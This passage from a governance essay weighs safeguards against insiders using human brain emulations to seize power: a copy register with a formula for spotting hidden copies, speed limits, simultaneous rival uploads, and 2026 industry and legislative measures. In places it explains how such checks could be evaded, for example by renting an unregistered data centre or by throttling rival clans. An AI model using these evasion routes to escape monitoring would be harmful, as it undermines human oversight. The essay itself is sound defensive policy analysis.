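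A register of running copies would record whose scan each copy came from, who approved it, when it started, where it runs and at what speed. Dearnaley's proposal that all copies of one person share a single vote would need something like this. To find copies that nobody had registered, inspectors could calculate

unexplained chips = chips in use − chips for registered copies − chips for other recorded work

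Suppose a million chips are in use, of which ten registered copies account for 200,000 and other recorded work for 770,000. The remaining 30,000 are unexplained, and they are enough to run a hidden copy. Running the copy slowly would not make it much easier to hide, because the chips must hold the whole brain's state in memory at any practical speed. A register would therefore help against an administrator with access to one data centre, but not against an executive who can rent another under a different company's name.

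A speed limit on emulations would give human overseers time to react. OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future* similarly calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Limiting the speed of emulations would not by itself limit their total labour, since a project could run more copies. A project worried about both speed and labour would have to limit the number of copies multiplied by their speed-up.

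If djbinder's hardware estimates are right, the first emulations would run at about human speed anyway. A limit of twice human speed would barely affect the project then, so that would be the easiest time to agree on one. The limit would hold the project back later, when a rival without one could get further ahead every month. Administrators could also raise the limit by changing the software, unless an outside body controlled the machines.

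### Uploading members of rival groups together

Members of the Extropians list debated uploading a group at the same time so that nobody would get a head start. Feygin and colleagues also hope to upload several people in the first round, from a variety of cultures, partly so that they would have company. Neither proposal ensures that the people uploaded would monitor each other. In a stronger version, several rival organisations, such as governments that distrust each other, would each nominate one person from outside the project. The nominees would all start at the same moment with the same number of chips.

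This would create several competing clans from the start, as Hanson's argument against a single ruler requires. If a million chips were split equally among five nominees, each would get 200,000, enough for ten copies. An insider who took over one clan would face four others of the same size.

Starting five rivals' emulations at the same time would be difficult in practice. djbinder allows two to four months to scan one brain, so a plant that scanned one at a time would need 10 to 20 months for all five. The first nominee's scan would be in storage for most of that time, and its sponsor would be tempted to run it early, so the plan depends on an independent party holding the scans. Scans could also fail. If each had a 10% chance of failing, all five would succeed only 59% of the time, and the groups would have to agree beforehand whether to wait for a replacement. Choosing rivals also would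 not restrain whoever runs the data centre, who could slow down four of the clans and speed up the fifth.

### What companies and governments had adopted by December 2026

No emulation project has adopted any of these safeguards, because no project to emulate a human exists. AI companies have adopted a few equivalents, mostly as voluntary promises. In 2023 seven companies promised to invest in "insider threat safeguards", according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). "Insider threat" usually refers to employees who might steal or sabotage something, rather than the people who run the company.

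In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and reports that the White House was considering making them binding. The accord had no deadlines until December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted several (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline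 for finishing.

Of these safeguards, the board committee may be the most useful against insiders, because a board can dismiss a chief executive, provided the executive does not control it. An external auditor could catch an administrator misusing computers, but only if the audit covered computer use as well as the behaviour of models.

Congress was considering stronger measures. The table compares three bills, as described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

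| Bill | Who would test AI models | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

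The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to insiders because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, not just before release. A chief executive could then no longer be sure of having a powerful model that nobody outside the company had examined. The sponsors also promised incident reporting and civil penalties in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). But the act was only a draft with one Republican backer, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

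California's SB 53, a binding law on frontier AI, protects some employees who report serious dangers. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. A federal discussion draft from June would also protect whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but it could override several state laws.

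None of these measures is aimed at brain emulation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The bills concern advanced AI models. These measures might still cover an emulation by accident, depending on their definitions. As passed in 2025, SB 53 applies to models trained on a broad data set using more than 10^26 computing operations. Engineers would copy most of an emulation's structure from a brain instead of training it, so the law probably wouldn't apply. The accord's auditors might still discover an emulation if one of the six companies ran it on computers the auditors were inspecting.

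Research ethics rules would also leave gaps. The genome guidance supplemented US regulations on human research subjects, which define a subject as a living individual. The regulations would therefore not cover a brain that someone donated before death, and it is unclear whether the resulting emulation would count as living. Lawmakers could deal with both gaps by including emulations in the definitions, preferably before a company has an emulation and a reason to lobby against the change.

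### Power for the people who run the safeguards

Each safeguard gives someone a new kind of control. A custodian who holds every scan could privately run an emulation from one. Whoever keeps the register of emulations could leave out a friend's copies, and government evaluators inside a company could report to a president who wants the company's technology for a coup. Many of these people would be insiders too, so the ban on uploading insiders should cover them.

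AI audits raise a similar concern. California and dozens of countries want to make them mandatory while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do and what can go wrong, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

The objection is serious, but it applies to some designs more than others. A project could give its overseers the power to stop an emulation but not to start one. The custodian would hold encrypted scans but have neither the key nor a data centre. Auditors could read the computer logs but not change them. Someone who corrupted the custodian or the auditors could delay the project or help to hide a plot, but would still need other people to run a private copy.

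The power to stop emulations can also do harm. Whoever can pause an emulation can threaten it, and a minister who can block one project may do so to protect another. If four bodies must approve each new copy, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing for selfish reasons, such refusals would block about 34% of copies. Requiring only three approvals would reduce this to about 5%, but a plotter would then need to corrupt only three bodies instead of four. An emulation should also be able to appeal to a court before anyone pauses it for long, though in an emergency the overseers would have to act first.

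The organisations involved would probably find it easiest to agree on these powers before any of them has a working scanner. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support protections against coups if they imagine not knowing what position they will end up in. Early on, the leaders of emulation projects really wouldn't know, and an executive who is unsure whether a rival will emulate a person first has a selfish reason to accept restrictions on whoever does.
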